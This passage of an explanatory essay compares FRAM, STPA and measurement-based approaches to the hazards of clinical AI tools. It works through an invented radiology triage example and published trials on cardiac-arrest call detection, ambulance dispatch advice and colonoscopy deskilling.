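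At this stage the long wait is rare. For every 1,000 scans, the tool misses 2 urgent ones, and one day in five is short-staffed, so about one scan in 2,500 is both urgent and postponed. In a department that takes 100 scans a day, that is roughly one every five working weeks. The radiologists who read the postponed scans each morning find almost nothing urgent, so the coordinator becomes more confident about postponing. The manager sees that the department copes with one fewer radiologist and moves one to other work. Before long the next-day list applies every day, and one scan in 500 is both urgent and a day late.

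The fourth step is to decide what to monitor or change. The hospital could track the age of the oldest unread scan, or how often the coordinator postpones scans. It could also go back to clearing the list every evening, or set a maximum wait. An FMEA team might have arrived at the same remedies, but an FMEA of the triage tool starts from the steps in which the tool is used, which don't include the staff rota. The FRAM team has the rota in its model because it asked what happens when somebody is away.

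I have to be fair to the FMEA team here, though: 

it is easy to draw a model with six functions once you know about the next-day list. McNab and colleagues needed 14 functions and another 17 in the background for their sepsis model, and all 14 outputs varied. One source of the variation was telephone staff who had learned to treat their official algorithm as "only a guide" and asked extra questions of their own. When everything varies, the team still has to work out which variations matter. Hollnagel suggests starting with functions that have many couplings, which in this case would point to ordering the list.

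Timing is another difficulty, because if the hospital had done the analysis before buying the tool, staff could only have described their work without it. If they said that somebody always stays late because any scan might be urgent, a good interviewer would ask whether anyone would still stay if software had already sorted the scans. Following the four steps makes an interviewer more likely to ask this, but the steps don't include the question.

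### Discussion or simulation

Analysts use FRAM in two ways, which Sujan, Pickup and colleagues (2022), in *Operationalising FRAM in Healthcare*, call reflexive and computational. In *reflexive FRAM*, the model structures a discussion. Each participant sees the work from a different position, and two analysts can reasonably produce different models. In *computational FRAM*, the model is meant to describe the system fairly objectively, sometimes with numbers, and different analysts should produce much the same one.

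In a study of blood thinners before heart and chest surgery at one Dutch and one Australian hospital, the discussion revealed that staff kept private checklists and notebooks their colleagues knew nothing about. Those checks weren't done when the owner was away. One group of clinicians believed a certain task was theirs, but others said the group often left it undone, so they did it themselves. This resembles the unassigned contour check that Nair and colleagues found with FMEA, but here the evidence came from people describing their actual work. Sujan and colleagues suggest that such a discussion may itself be an intervention, although the study did not check whether anything changed afterwards.

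Their computational example is a neurosurgery unit. The model grew to 64 functions, too many to take in from the diagram. The researchers asked 15 staff how much each function varied, turned the answers into probabilities, and ran a simulation to rank the couplings. The highest-ranked couplings concerned communication, and the surgical team agreed on four moments to stop and check that everyone was ready.

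Patriarca, Di Gravio and Costantino (2017), in *A Monte Carlo evolution of the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM)*, explain one way of assigning the numbers. Each coupling gets an index:

Index = T × P × aₜ × aₚ × e

T scores the timing of the output as 1 for on time, 2 for too early, 3 for too late and 4 for not at all. P scores its precision, from 1 for precise to 4 for wrong. The factors aₜ and aₚ describe how the timing and precision affect the next function. Each is 2 if the effect amplifies variability, 0.5 if it absorbs it, and 1 if there is no effect. Finally, e represents the conditions on the day. For each condition, experts multiply a rating of how disruptive it is (1, 2 or 4) by its impact on the function (0, 0.5 or 1). They average the results to get e, with a minimum of 1.

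For the coupling between ordering the list and reading the scans, suppose that unflagged scans typically reach the radiologists too late (3), that the order is acceptable (2), and that the lateness amplifies variability (2) while the imprecision has no further effect (1). On an ordinary day e is 1, and the index is 3 × 2 × 2 × 1 × 1 = 12. On a bad day, staffing is highly disruptive with full impact (4 × 1 = 4) and the number of scans is slightly disruptive with moderate impact (2 × 0.5 = 1). The average of these, 2.5, becomes e and raises the index to 30.

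A typically late output is sometimes on time, so the method replaces the fixed scores for timing and precision with probabilities. In the published example, a typically late output has a 70% chance of being too late, 15% of being on time, 10% of not arriving and 5% of being early. An output with typically acceptable precision has a 70% chance of being acceptable, 20% of being imprecise, and 5% each of being precise or wrong. A computer draws scores from these distributions many times (a *Monte Carlo simulation*). The analyst chooses a threshold and a confidence level, and treats a coupling as critical if too few of the results stay within the threshold.

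With a threshold of 30 and a confidence level of 90%, the scan-list coupling passes on an ordinary day because 99.5% of results are 30 or lower. On a bad day only about 73% are, so the coupling becomes critical. This is the right answer, but the example was set up to produce it, and the formula can rank only couplings that somebody has already put in the model.

The index also multiplies ranks, so it shares the weakness of FMEA's risk priority number. Patriarca and colleagues tried their method on aircraft or vehicles wrongly entering a runway, with three experts choosing the weights. Running the simulation more times captures those experts' beliefs more precisely but doesn't make the beliefs more accurate. Hollnagel describes FRAM as mainly qualitative because there is no generally accepted way to express variability in numbers. For a model with 64 functions, a rough ranking may still be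 better than none if the team uses it to decide what to discuss first.

### Putting Safety-II into practice

Verhagen and colleagues are sympathetic to Safety-II but describe several reasons why hospitals struggle to use it. One is that the theory gives managers little guidance on combining it with what they already do. They propose using checklists and strict procedures for repetitive, predictable tasks, and giving large teams that treat patients with several illnesses room to adapt. The scan list shows that the two approaches are hard to separate. Reading a queue of scans is repetitive work that suits a strict same-day rule, but the hospital would not have known it needed one until somebody studied how the staff adapted.

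It is also hard to get from a FRAM description to an improvement. FRAM's advice is to dampen variability that is getting out of control, and the obvious way is to restrict what people may do, which is the Safety-I remedy that Hollnagel set out to replace. Sujan and colleagues also find the fourth step badly underspecified. Verhagen's group would rather strengthen the staff's ability to monitor, respond, anticipate and learn. A study of a surgical emergency unit in England tried this, and its suggestions included more opportunities for informal discussion and for learning between departments. Sujan and colleagues acknowledge that such advice may be too generic to act on directly. For the scan list, a maximum waiting time would do more good than more informal discussion, even though it is an old-fashioned constraint.

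Hospitals also have almost unlimited everyday work to study, and they already struggle to investigate all their adverse events. Verhagen and colleagues suggest building on existing investigations. Investigators could ask what was ordinary about a case as well as what was unusual, and doctors could discuss cases that went as expected in the meetings where they review deaths and complications. This is realistic, but a hospital that chooses its topics from past incidents may not look at its scan list until a patient is harmed.

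Finally, researchers have applied FRAM in many settings but, according to Verhagen and colleagues, often struggle to show that the work improved afterwards. Sujan and colleagues are unusually frank about this in their account of a FRAM project on fluoride varnish for children's teeth in Scotland. They say that simply interviewing dentists about what stopped them from applying the varnish might have led to similar recommendations, and that nobody can tell without a controlled trial.

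Verhagen and colleagues want researchers to state how each intervention is supposed to work, so that others can test the claim. They also see a paradox in judging Safety-II by counting adverse events, which is a Safety-I measure, and suggest borrowing methods from education, such as portfolios in which an organisation documents how well it learns. A good portfolio would not show whether a hospital's patients were safer, but counting successes might. One such measure is the share of urgent scans read within 12 hours, which the next-day list would have cut from nearly 100% to 90% in the invented hospital.

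## The case for analysing control: STPA

Nancy Leveson would start with the maximum waiting time. In her view, a hospital should first decide which states it must never enter, such as leaving an urgent scan unread overnight, and then design the work to avoid them. Her method for this, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), covers such states whether or not any part of the system has failed.

### Accidents as inadequate control

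STPA is based on an accident model called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), in which every accident is a case of inadequate control over a hazard. Control can be inadequate because a part broke, or because nobody made sure that working parts would operate safely together.

Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* uses the term *component interaction accident* for an accident in which every part worked, such as the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. Leveson and Thomas describe another, which happened while Navy aircraft were ferrying missiles. In a planned test, a pilot aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile. Apparently nobody knew that the software could substitute a different missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software fired a live missile from a better position.

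The pilot had followed instructions and the software had done what its designers intended, so more reliable software would still have fired the live missile. To prevent the accident, someone would have had to block the substitution during tests, or at least tell the pilot about it.

Leveson uses the word *control* broadly. If every airline chose its own routes and times, too many aircraft might try to land at Heathrow at 5 pm, even though each airline had planned sensibly. Air traffic control prevents this by giving pilots instructions. Mechanical interlocks, government regulations and a hospital's rule about its reading list are also controls.

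In each case a *controller*, which can be a person, an organisation or a program, issues *control actions* and receives *feedback* about their effects. It chooses its actions using a *process model*, its picture of the current situation. Many accidents start when that picture is wrong. The Navy pilot, for example, had no reason to think that any missile except the dummy would leave the aircraft. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) point out in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* that control systems containing AI can also create risk while every component behaves as intended.

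### The four steps on the scan list

An STPA team begins with the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. For the invented hospital, the loss is that a patient dies or suffers lasting injury because treatment starts too late. The hazard is that an urgent scan is still unread six hours after the radiographer took it. Doctors would have to set the six-hour limit, since STPA offers no way to calculate it. Leveson and Thomas write "TBD" for most such numbers in their examples.

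They also insist that a hazard should describe the state of the whole system without mentioning any component. STPA therefore treats "The AI tool misses an urgent scan", the top row of the hospital's FMEA, as one possible cause of a hazard rather than a hazard itself. Starting from the unread scan means a team still has to ask why nobody read it, whereas a team that starts from the missed scan will tend to think about the tool's accuracy.

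The team then turns the hazard into a constraint that no urgent scan may stay unread for more than six hours. Nobody knows which scans are urgent until someone has read them, so the hospital can enforce this only by applying the limit to all scans. This rules out the next-day list before the team has discussed how anyone uses the AI tool.

In the second step, the team draws the *control structure*, a diagram of who controls what and what feedback each controller gets. The hospital's diagram has three controllers.

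| Controller | Control actions | Feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manager | Sets staffing and the rules for the list | Number of reports per day |
| Coordinator | Orders the list and postpones scans | The tool's flags, the length of the queue, and radiologists' comments on yesterday's postponed scans |
| Radiologists | Read scans and write reports | The scans they open |

The AI tool is not in the first column because it only supplies information. If it moved scans to the next day by itself, it would be a controller too. Leveson and Thomas say that drawing the diagram can itself expose a flaw, such as a controller who lacks the feedback to choose safe actions. Here the coordinator decides which scans can wait but cannot tell which unflagged scans are urgent, and nobody receives the age of the oldest unread scan.

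The third step is to find the *unsafe control actions*. A control action can lead to a hazard in four ways, and the team checks each action in the diagram for all four. The table shows these four ways for the coordinator's decision to postpone a scan until the next day.

| How the action can be unsafe | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Not given | On an overloaded day the coordinator postpones nothing, and urgent scans wait behind routine check-ups |
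| Given | The coordinator postpones a scan that is urgent and unread |
| Given at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The coordinator postpones scans before the tool has processed them |
| Stopped too soon or kept up too long | A scan postponed on Friday stays postponed until Monday |

The Friday example is new. Until now the next-day list has meant a 24-hour wait, but in a department that reads no routine scans at weekends, the wait would sometimes be 72 hours.

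The rest of the analysis follows the action in the second row, postponing a scan that is urgent and unread. The description of an unsafe control action has to include the real situation in which the action is dangerous. "The coordinator postpones a scan in the mistaken belief that it can wait" would instead give the cause of the action, which belongs in the fourth step.

In that step the team writes *loss scenarios*, which explain why somebody would take the unsafe action. The controller may have broken down, followed a bad rule, obeyed a bad instruction or misunderstood the situation. The team also considers safe decisions that nobody carries out. For example, the coordinator might keep a scan on today's list, but the shift might end before anyone opens it.

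In one possible scenario, the coordinator postpones an urgent scan because experience suggests that unflagged scans can wait. Postponed scans are indeed hardly ever urgent, but when one is, the patient goes to a ward for treatment and nobody tells the coordinator how the delay affected the patient.

The team therefore requires the worklist software to block any postponement that would keep an unread scan waiting for more than six hours. This means somebody will have to stay late on short-staffed days, as they did before the hospital had the tool.

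A team could have written the six-hour constraint before the hospital bought the tool, because it came from the first step, although the scenario about the next-day list is easier to write after seeing the list. The staff might have objected that somebody always stayed late anyway. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to keep an unsafe control action even if a safeguard exists, since the safeguard may not work in the worst case. An STPA team would therefore have had a reason to write the constraint down while the habit of staying late still made it look unnecessary. This gives STPA an advantage over FMEA and FRAM in this example.

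The advantage depends on where the team draws the boundary of the system. Leveson and Thomas recommend including the parts over which the designers have some control. For the tool's manufacturer, that could mean only the software and its instructions. The diagram would then contain no coordinator, and nobody would ask about postponing scans. Leveson and Thomas also call their four categories "provably complete", but this applies only to the categories. A team can fill in all four and still miss the situation that makes an action dangerous.

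According to Leveson and Thomas, many evaluations have compared STPA with older methods, and in each one STPA found every scenario the older methods found, plus many more, at much lower cost. They developed STPA, and their evidence includes presentations at their own workshops, so the claim needs independent support. A 2025 STPA study of frontier AI by Simon Mylius found causal factors that an unstructured analysis may miss.

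### Leveson's objections to Safety-II

Leveson (2020) criticised Hollnagel's Safety-II at length in *Safety III*. She returned to the critique in a 2026 paper on healthcare, *Safety-III*, whose title is her term for safety engineering based on systems theory. Hollnagel does not appear to have published a direct reply, but he and several colleagues had already addressed some of the same points in a white paper written in about 2013 for EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation.

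Leveson's most basic complaint is that hardly anyone practises Safety-I, the approach Hollnagel wants to supplement. No industry just waits for accidents. Hospitals sterilise their instruments before a patient gets infected, and aircraft designers use male and female connectors so that mechanics can't join the wrong wires. She also denies that engineers see people mainly as a hazard. They keep pilots in cockpits because pilots can handle events that nobody planned for.

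Hollnagel and colleagues do call Safety-I "reactive" in their white paper, but their definition includes responding to anything "categorised as an unacceptable risk", which leaves room for some prevention. Leveson's own paper also supports part of their description of Safety-I. In her comparison table, standard safety engineering explains hazards by linear chains of failure events, and investigators look for a root cause.

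Leveson has a better case about her own work. Hollnagel and colleagues list STAMP among the Safety-I models because it lets an investigator reason backwards from an accident to its causes. But they also say Safety-I assumes that analysts can understand a system by taking it apart, and that each component either works or fails. Leveson built STAMP because she rejects the first assumption and thinks accidents can happen when all the components work.

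The closest thing to a direct reply to the 2020 paper is Patientsikkerhed's *Safety III; more of a prequel than a sequel*, published on a Danish patient-safety website. It argues that the number three is misleading because Leveson is reviving ideas from the Second World War. Leveson would probably not object, since she writes that engineers have used parts of her approach for 70 years. The reply does not settle whether the older ideas are better.

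Leveson also objects that Hollnagel never defines "going right". Patients enjoying their hospital meals would count, and so would a hospital raising its profits by cutting staff. Hollnagel and colleagues do define it, as everyday work that "achieves its stated purposes". This excludes the meals, at least in a discussion of scan queues, but it doesn't exclude the next-day list. The department's stated purpose might well be to clear each day's list on time, and postponing scans achieves that.

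Counting the urgent scans read within 12 hours would be a better measure, but someone would first have to decide how long a delay is dangerous in order to choose that limit. Leveson's analysts make the same decision when they define the hazard.

Her next objection is that more success need not mean less harm. A chemical plant can produce more chemicals and release more toxic waste in the same year. Hollnagel and colleagues write that the level of safety rises with the number of things that go right. This has to be true in their usual illustration, because the total is fixed at 10,000 events and every event that doesn't go wrong counts as going right. It no longer has to be true if the total changes. Suppose the invented hospital grows from 1,000 scans a month to 1,500 and keeps its next-day list. Scans without a dangerous delay rise from 998 to 1,497, but dangerous delays also rise, from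 two to three.

A defender of Safety-II could fix this by using percentages, which stay at 99.8% and 0.2%. Percentages would not help with the chemical plant, though, because a tonne of product and a release of toxic waste are different kinds of event. The manager cannot infer anything about one from a rise in the other.

Finally, Leveson argues that learning from success makes people overconfident. When nothing bad happens, people believe that the risk has fallen, although only their perception has changed. Hospitals used the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, hundreds of times before it massively overdosed a patient. A design flaw combined with a gradual change in how the operators worked caused the overdose. Leveson also draws on Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, who thought that people under pressure to be efficient drift towards the boundary of safe behaviour. They can't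 see the boundary before they cross it, and sometimes they can't see it afterwards either.

The scan coordinator, who grew more confident with every harmless morning, fits this description very well.

Hollnagel and colleagues anticipated the danger. They tell organisations to "remain sensitive to the possibility of failure" and to resist confirmation bias, the tendency to notice only what supports an existing belief. This advice is sensible, but it isn't a procedure. Leveson goes too far in saying that the Safety-II literature contains no way of anticipating problems, because she overlooks FRAM and its results with the two draft guidelines for intensive care.

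In her objection, Leveson also conflates two ways of learning from success. The coordinator concludes from past success that postponing scans is safe. An analyst who studies the same successes asks what made them possible, and could discover that they depended on somebody staying late. Leveson sees little point in this because she thinks investigators already know how things usually go right. "We trained people or designed devices to do those things," she writes. But nobody had trained the hospital secretary whom Verhagen and colleagues describe to keep a private checklist for patients on blood thinners.

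One of Leveson's own cases suggests the same. A nurse did not give a patient a drug before an operation. The nurse had never given it before similar operations, and leaving it out had never done harm. This operation was of a new type that required the drug, but nobody had told the nurse. The handover between doctor and nurse didn't cover it, the electronic record didn't specify who was responsible, and everyone assumed somebody else was giving it. Investigators using Leveson's approach worked out why only after three such incidents. To do so, they had to find out how the handover normally went and why it had always been good enough.

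### Limits first or practice first

The two camps still agree that a complex accident has no single root cause. Leveson's main example is the gas leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, which killed at least 2,000 people in 1984. The plant's owner and the Indian government blamed a worker who had washed out some pipes without inserting a safety disk. But the company had also switched off the refrigeration unit to save money, raised the temperature alarm's threshold from 11 to 20 degrees to match, and halved the maintenance and operating staff. Leveson thinks that if the worker had inserted the disk, something else would have set off an accident. She quotes Rasmussen's remark that "a quite normal variation in somebody's behavior" can be enough to cause one, a view close to Hollnagel's own.

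They also agree that variation is often useful. Leveson says that people usually vary their work for very good reasons, and that engineers count on operators to abandon a procedure when it becomes unsafe. She adds that people can adapt only if the system lets them notice the problem, get accurate information in time and intervene. The operators at the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011 were highly trained, but the tsunami flooded the electrical equipment in the basement and left them without working instruments. The scan coordinator likewise can't adapt to a missed scan that looks like all the others.

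Leveson and Hollnagel disagree about what to do first. Provan, Woods and colleagues, in *Safety II professionals*, describe two modes of safety management, centralised control and guided adaptability. Leveson leans towards control, though she wants it built into the system's design. On one reading (Surfing Complexity, 2024), she means that the design should contain the controls that keep a system safe, so that any accident can be traced to a design error. Hollnagel thinks designers can't know enough for this because modern systems change before anyone has finished describing them, so he would begin with how people actually work.

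The disagreement is sharpest over people. Leveson and Thomas analyse a flight crew and a brake controller using the same four kinds of unsafe control action. Hollnagel, quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, accepts safety assessments of technical systems but calls the same questions about people and organisations less meaningful, "if not outright meaningless". He and his colleagues also write that "safety cannot be managed by imposing constraints on normal work", because the same variability produces both successes and failures.

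Leveson considers this an overgeneralisation and gives the locked cockpit door as a counterexample. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out and flew the aircraft into a mountain, so the lock can do harm. She would still keep it because attempts to break into a cockpit are much more likely than a lockout like this one, and crews now have override codes. The white paper ends more mildly than it begins, recommending that organisations manage variability "rather than just constraining it".

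For the scan list, Leveson's order seems better. The hospital does not need a full description of its reading room to know that an urgent scan should not go unread overnight, and the six-hour limit would protect patients from shortcuts nobody has invented yet. Hollnagel's order would leave patients unprotected until someone had studied the work.

But under this limit, the radiologists have to read all 884 unflagged scans on the same day to find the two missed patients. STPA is a worst-case method and doesn't estimate whether this is the best use of their time, and neither does Safety-II. *A risk science perspective on the discussion concerning Safety I, Safety II* (Aven, 2022) finds that the literature on all three approaches deals with risk only to a limited degree.

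A limit also has to be workable when the department is busy. Leveson reports that hospitals have introduced many safety controls, such as checklists and a pause before each procedure, and that doctors and nurses often waive them to keep up with the workload. If the invented hospital imposes its six-hour rule without paying for the extra hours, a tired radiologist might open the last forty scans for a few seconds each so that the software counts them as read. The worklist would then show that the department had met the limit every day, and the manager would have to watch the radiologists at work to discover that scans were being skipped.

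## The case for measurement: model tests, trials and monitoring

To find out whether tired radiologists would skim forty scans to satisfy a six-hour rule, the hospital could introduce the rule and record how long each scan stays open, since nobody can work out the answer on paper. People who favour measurement would treat most questions about AI hazards this way, because a trial or a monitoring programme shows which of the events listed in a hazard analysis happen.

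The case for measurement is strongest when an analyst can make two opposite predictions that both sound right. For example, an AI might listen to emergency calls and alert the dispatcher when it suspects that someone's heart has stopped. Dispatchers might trust it too much and send ambulances to people who don't need them, or they might get so used to false alarms that they ignore the real ones. An STPA team would rightly record both possibilities, but the remedies conflict. Alerts should be easy to overrule if the danger is blind trust, and hard to overrule if the danger is that dispatchers ignore them. To choose between these designs, the service has to know how its own dispatchers respond to alerts.

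Measurement can also show that a hazard is too rare to justify the cost of a remedy, or that a tool with known hazards still saves lives overall. None of the three analytical methods can settle such questions.

### How much of the system an evaluation includes

A *model evaluation* tests an AI by itself. Accuracy studies and benchmarks compare its output with answers that experts have already supplied, as in the invented hospital's test on 1,000 scans. In *red-teaming*, testers deliberately try to provoke bad output, for example by giving the triage tool blurred scans or patients with unusual anatomy. They can find rare failures that a benchmark would miss, but their results don't show how often those failures will occur in practice. Red teams usually target the model, but they could attack the department's procedures too. If the hospital had asked a red team to get an urgent scan left unread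 overnight, somebody might have thought of the next-day list.

In *silent running*, the AI processes live cases but the staff don't see its output. This shows how the AI performs with the hospital's current patients and equipment without putting anyone at risk. But radiologists who can't see the flags will keep reading the whole list, so they won't develop new habits.

Other evaluations interview the staff. Naicker, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing an Artificial Intelligence Decision Support System in Radiology*, held 43 interviews at a public hospital in Brisbane before, during and after it introduced an AI tool for chest CT scans. Four radiologists had tried the tool in 2021 and liked it. Before the full rollout, the staff mostly expected organisational problems. Once they were using it, they talked more about its accuracy, its connections with other systems and the amount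 of information it gave them. Some had started to use it as a second check on their own reading. The researchers identified 56 distinct barriers before the rollout and 82 afterwards, while the number of things that helped rose from 18 to 33. These counts don't measure risk, but they suggest that interviews held before a tool arrives will miss much of what staff later find important.

A *randomised trial* assigns the AI by chance and compares outcomes with and without it. *Incident reports* cover only what staff notice and consider worth reporting, which would not include a scan waiting its turn on the next-day list. *Long-term monitoring* repeats the same measurements for months or years, so it can detect changes too slow to notice from day to day.

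### An AI that listens to emergency calls

*Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* (Sujan, Thimbleby and Habli, 2022) reports that when someone's heart stops outside hospital, every minute's delay before defibrillation reduces the chance of survival by about 10%. Dispatchers fail to recognise about a quarter of these cardiac arrests during the call. Software from the Danish company Corti is meant to help them. Every second, it calculates the probability of a cardiac arrest from the conversation so far, and it shows a conspicuous alert on the dispatcher's main screen if the probability passes a set threshold.

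The software did well in model evaluations. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* reports an early test on 108,607 recorded calls to the Copenhagen emergency service. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) then measured the software's accuracy on 169,049 live calls.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
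| --- | --- | --- |
| AI, recorded calls | 84.1% | 97.3% |
| AI, live calls | 85.0% | 97.4% |
| Dispatchers, live calls | 77.5% | 99.6% |

The AI recognised more cardiac arrests than trained nurses and paramedics did, and the test on recordings had predicted its live accuracy almost perfectly. (It did miss a quarter of all calls during the study because its servers were too small for the job.)

Blomberg and colleagues also ran a randomised trial to see whether the alerts helped. From September 2018 to December 2019, they randomised 5,242 calls that the AI had flagged as suspected cardiac arrests. Dispatchers saw the alert in one group of calls, while in the other the software recorded it without showing it. Dispatchers could ignore an alert, but if they accepted it, they had to send an ambulance and a doctor immediately.

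Most of the alerts were false. The researchers excluded those and some other calls, such as ones where somebody had started resuscitation before phoning. This left 654 confirmed cardiac arrests.

| | Alert hidden | Alert shown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confirmed cardiac arrests | 336 | 318 |
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 304 (90.5%) | 296 (93.1%) |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
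| Dispatcher began resuscitation instructions | 208 (61.9%) | 206 (64.8%) |

None of the differences is statistically significant (for recognition, p = 0.15). On average the alert appeared about 20 seconds before the dispatcher recognised the arrest, but dispatchers who saw it were no faster than those who didn't.

The AI's 85% and the dispatchers' 93% don't show that the dispatchers were better, because the 85% is a share of all cardiac arrests and the 93% is a share of those the AI had already flagged. The AI's own recognition rate on the trial's 654 calls is 100%, because the trial included only calls it had flagged. The alerts could therefore have raised the dispatchers' rate by at most 9.5 percentage points, from 90.5% to 100%. The rate was 2.6 points higher with the alerts, a difference that may be due to chance.

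The small number of missed arrests also limits what we can learn from the trial. The researchers had planned for a difference of 10 points, the AI's lead over dispatchers in their earlier study, but this turned out to be more than the alerts could achieve. A rough 95% confidence interval, calculated from the counts in the table, runs from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 6.8 points. So the alerts may have done nothing, or they may have prevented up to about 70% of the misses. The trial does make it very unlikely that dispatchers acted on nearly every alert.

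### Why the better model didn't produce a better team

An alert helps only if the AI flags a cardiac arrest that the dispatcher would have missed and the dispatcher believes the alert. Without alerts, dispatchers would have missed about 30 (9.5%) of the 318 arrests in the group that saw alerts, but they missed 22. Taking the figures at face value, the alerts prevented about 8 misses. No accuracy test could have produced that estimate, because it depends on how dispatchers respond to alerts.

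Dispatchers had good reason to be sceptical. Only 1,110 of the 169,049 calls concerned a confirmed cardiac arrest that the ambulance crew had not witnessed. With a sensitivity of 85.0% and a specificity of 97.4%, the AI flags about 944 of these calls and about 4,370 of the others, so more than four in five alerts are false. The scan coordinator likewise has good evidence that the usual case is harmless but cannot tell which cases are the exceptions.

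If dispatchers had acted on every alert in both groups, they would have recognised another 54 arrests and sent 1,519 more full emergency responses. That is about 28 extra responses per additional arrest recognised, and a 2.7% increase in ambulances sent with lights and sirens. This seems worthwhile unless the extra journeys delay ambulances for other patients. The trial didn't test for such delays, but ambulance services can use its figures to debate the trade-off.

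False alarms are only one possible explanation. The software gave no reasons for its predictions, as *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out, so a dispatcher could not check whether a prediction was based on something useful. Blomberg and colleagues think they should have trained the dispatchers more. They also suggest that dispatchers may have learned from the alerts they saw and then done better on calls where the alert was hidden, which would make the alerts look less useful than they were. The trial recorded dispatchers' results but not the reasons for them, so it can't separate these explanations.

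The gap between the AI's performance and the team's is a missed benefit and hasn't harmed anyone. It could become a hazard if an ambulance service cut its dispatchers' training because the AI recognises 85% of cardiac arrests.

A newer trial shows that dispatchers do sometimes follow an AI's advice. *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) studied two Swedish control rooms when one ambulance became free and several low-priority patients were waiting. The dispatcher selected the patients, and in half the cases the AI then marked the one with the highest predicted risk. The researchers counted a decision as correct if the ambulance went to the patient whose vital signs later proved to be the worst.

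| | Advice hidden | Advice shown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cases | 585 | 660 |
| Dispatcher chose the AI's patient | 54.0% | 80.9% |
| Decision was correct | 62.5% | 68.3% |

Choosing at random would have been correct 55.7% of the time, so the task is hard for everybody. The improvement is only just significant (p = 0.047), and Spangler and colleagues warn that it can lose significance if the random numbers used to fill in missing data change. They estimate that dispatchers who always followed the AI would have been correct in 72.2% of cases.

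Swedish dispatchers may have followed the AI's advice because of when they received it. They had to choose between patients anyway and asked the AI at that moment, whereas the Copenhagen alert interrupted a conversation with a frightened caller. The trials differ in many other ways, so this is a guess. Giving people more information about the AI's reliability isn't always enough, either. The Swedish software showed whether the AI was confident, and its confident advice was correct more often (78.5% against 67.4%), but dispatchers followed confident and unconfident advice about equally often.

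The dispatchers also adapted to the trial. When the software hid the AI's advice, some seem to have pressed the button again in the hope of seeing it. The researchers had expected this and written code to block it. Even so, they had to discard 350 cases for repeated comparisons, and 200 of these had started in the group without advice, when about half would be expected.

### What the Welsh project added

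*On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues, 2021) reports that Copenhagen was still using its software in July 2021, six months after the trial's results came out. The Welsh Ambulance Service was also interested in the software. Wales has long rural journeys, its own variety of English and callers who speak Welsh, so the Danish accuracy figures might not apply there. The ASSIST project set out to study the software as one part of an ambulance service.

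In their protocol for ASSIST, Sujan and colleagues planned to interview 15 to 20 people, including call handlers, paramedics, managers and IT staff, about how the AI might change their work, how much autonomy it should have, what training staff would need and how to investigate an incident. The team would then analyse hazards and derive safety requirements, starting with the ambulance service as a whole and working down to the AI and its screen display. They would also test the software in a simulated control room, measuring how quickly people recognised a cardiac arrest and acted, and how heavy they found their workload. The results would go into a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use.

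The University of York's progress summary, *ASsuring Safe artificial Intelligence in ambulance Service 999 Triaging (ASSIST)*, reports that the project team finished the interviews, set safety requirements for the service and began the safety case. It doesn't name any hazards or requirements.

The later stages ran into a legal problem. To adapt the software to Wales, Corti needed recordings of Welsh emergency calls. Rees, Holding and Sujan (2023), in *Information governance as a socio-technical process*, explain that the team could not fully anonymise these, because a voice can identify the speaker. Asking callers for permission might have distressed people who had phoned about a dying relative. Patients are usually presumed to consent to the use of their data, but only for their own care, which doesn't include testing software. The negotiations lasted more than 18 months, and data-sharing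 questions took up most of the two-year project.

ASSIST therefore doesn't explain the Danish result, and didn't predict it. The team presented the idea for the project in 2020, but the protocol appeared in June 2022 and cites the trial, with the criticism that it did not investigate why the dispatchers failed to improve. The protocol's table of general challenges for AI in healthcare includes overreliance and loss of skill, but not people ignoring good advice, which is closer to what seems to have happened in Copenhagen.

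The planned simulation might still provide an explanation. Dispatchers could handle the same simulated calls with and without reasons attached to the alerts, and with different rates of false alarms. If they followed more of the true alerts when there were fewer false alarms, a service would know to work on the false-alarm rate before spending money on training. The simulation would need far fewer people than the trial and put no patients at risk, though dispatchers may behave differently when they know no lives are at stake.

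### Colonoscopy and the loss of skill

Overreliance can harm patients through automation bias and deskilling. An evaluator can test for automation bias in an afternoon by giving people some wrong suggestions and counting how many they accept. Deskilling, in which people get worse at a task because a machine has been doing part of it for them, takes longer to develop and may not show until the machine is switched off.

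Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for deskilling among doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. The doctors find and remove adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious growths on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with a higher rate are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

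Four Polish clinics introduced the AI at the end of 2021 as part of a larger trial, in which the software switched on automatically for some days and off for others. This let the researchers see how doctors performed without the AI once they had got used to having it. They compared examinations done without the AI after its introduction with ones from the three months before, leaving out each clinic's first 100 examinations after the introduction. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years in the profession.

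| Period | AI | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the AI arrived | None | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards | On | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). According to Fortune (2025), the result surprised Romańczyk, who suspects overreliance is part of the cause.

An ordinary randomised trial compares only the conditions in the last two rows, which would show the AI improving detection by 2.9 points. If doctors in the control group have lost some of their skill by using the AI on other days, the trial will exaggerate the AI's benefit. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that this may have happened in earlier trials. A randomised trial can miss an emergent hazard that affects both of its groups.

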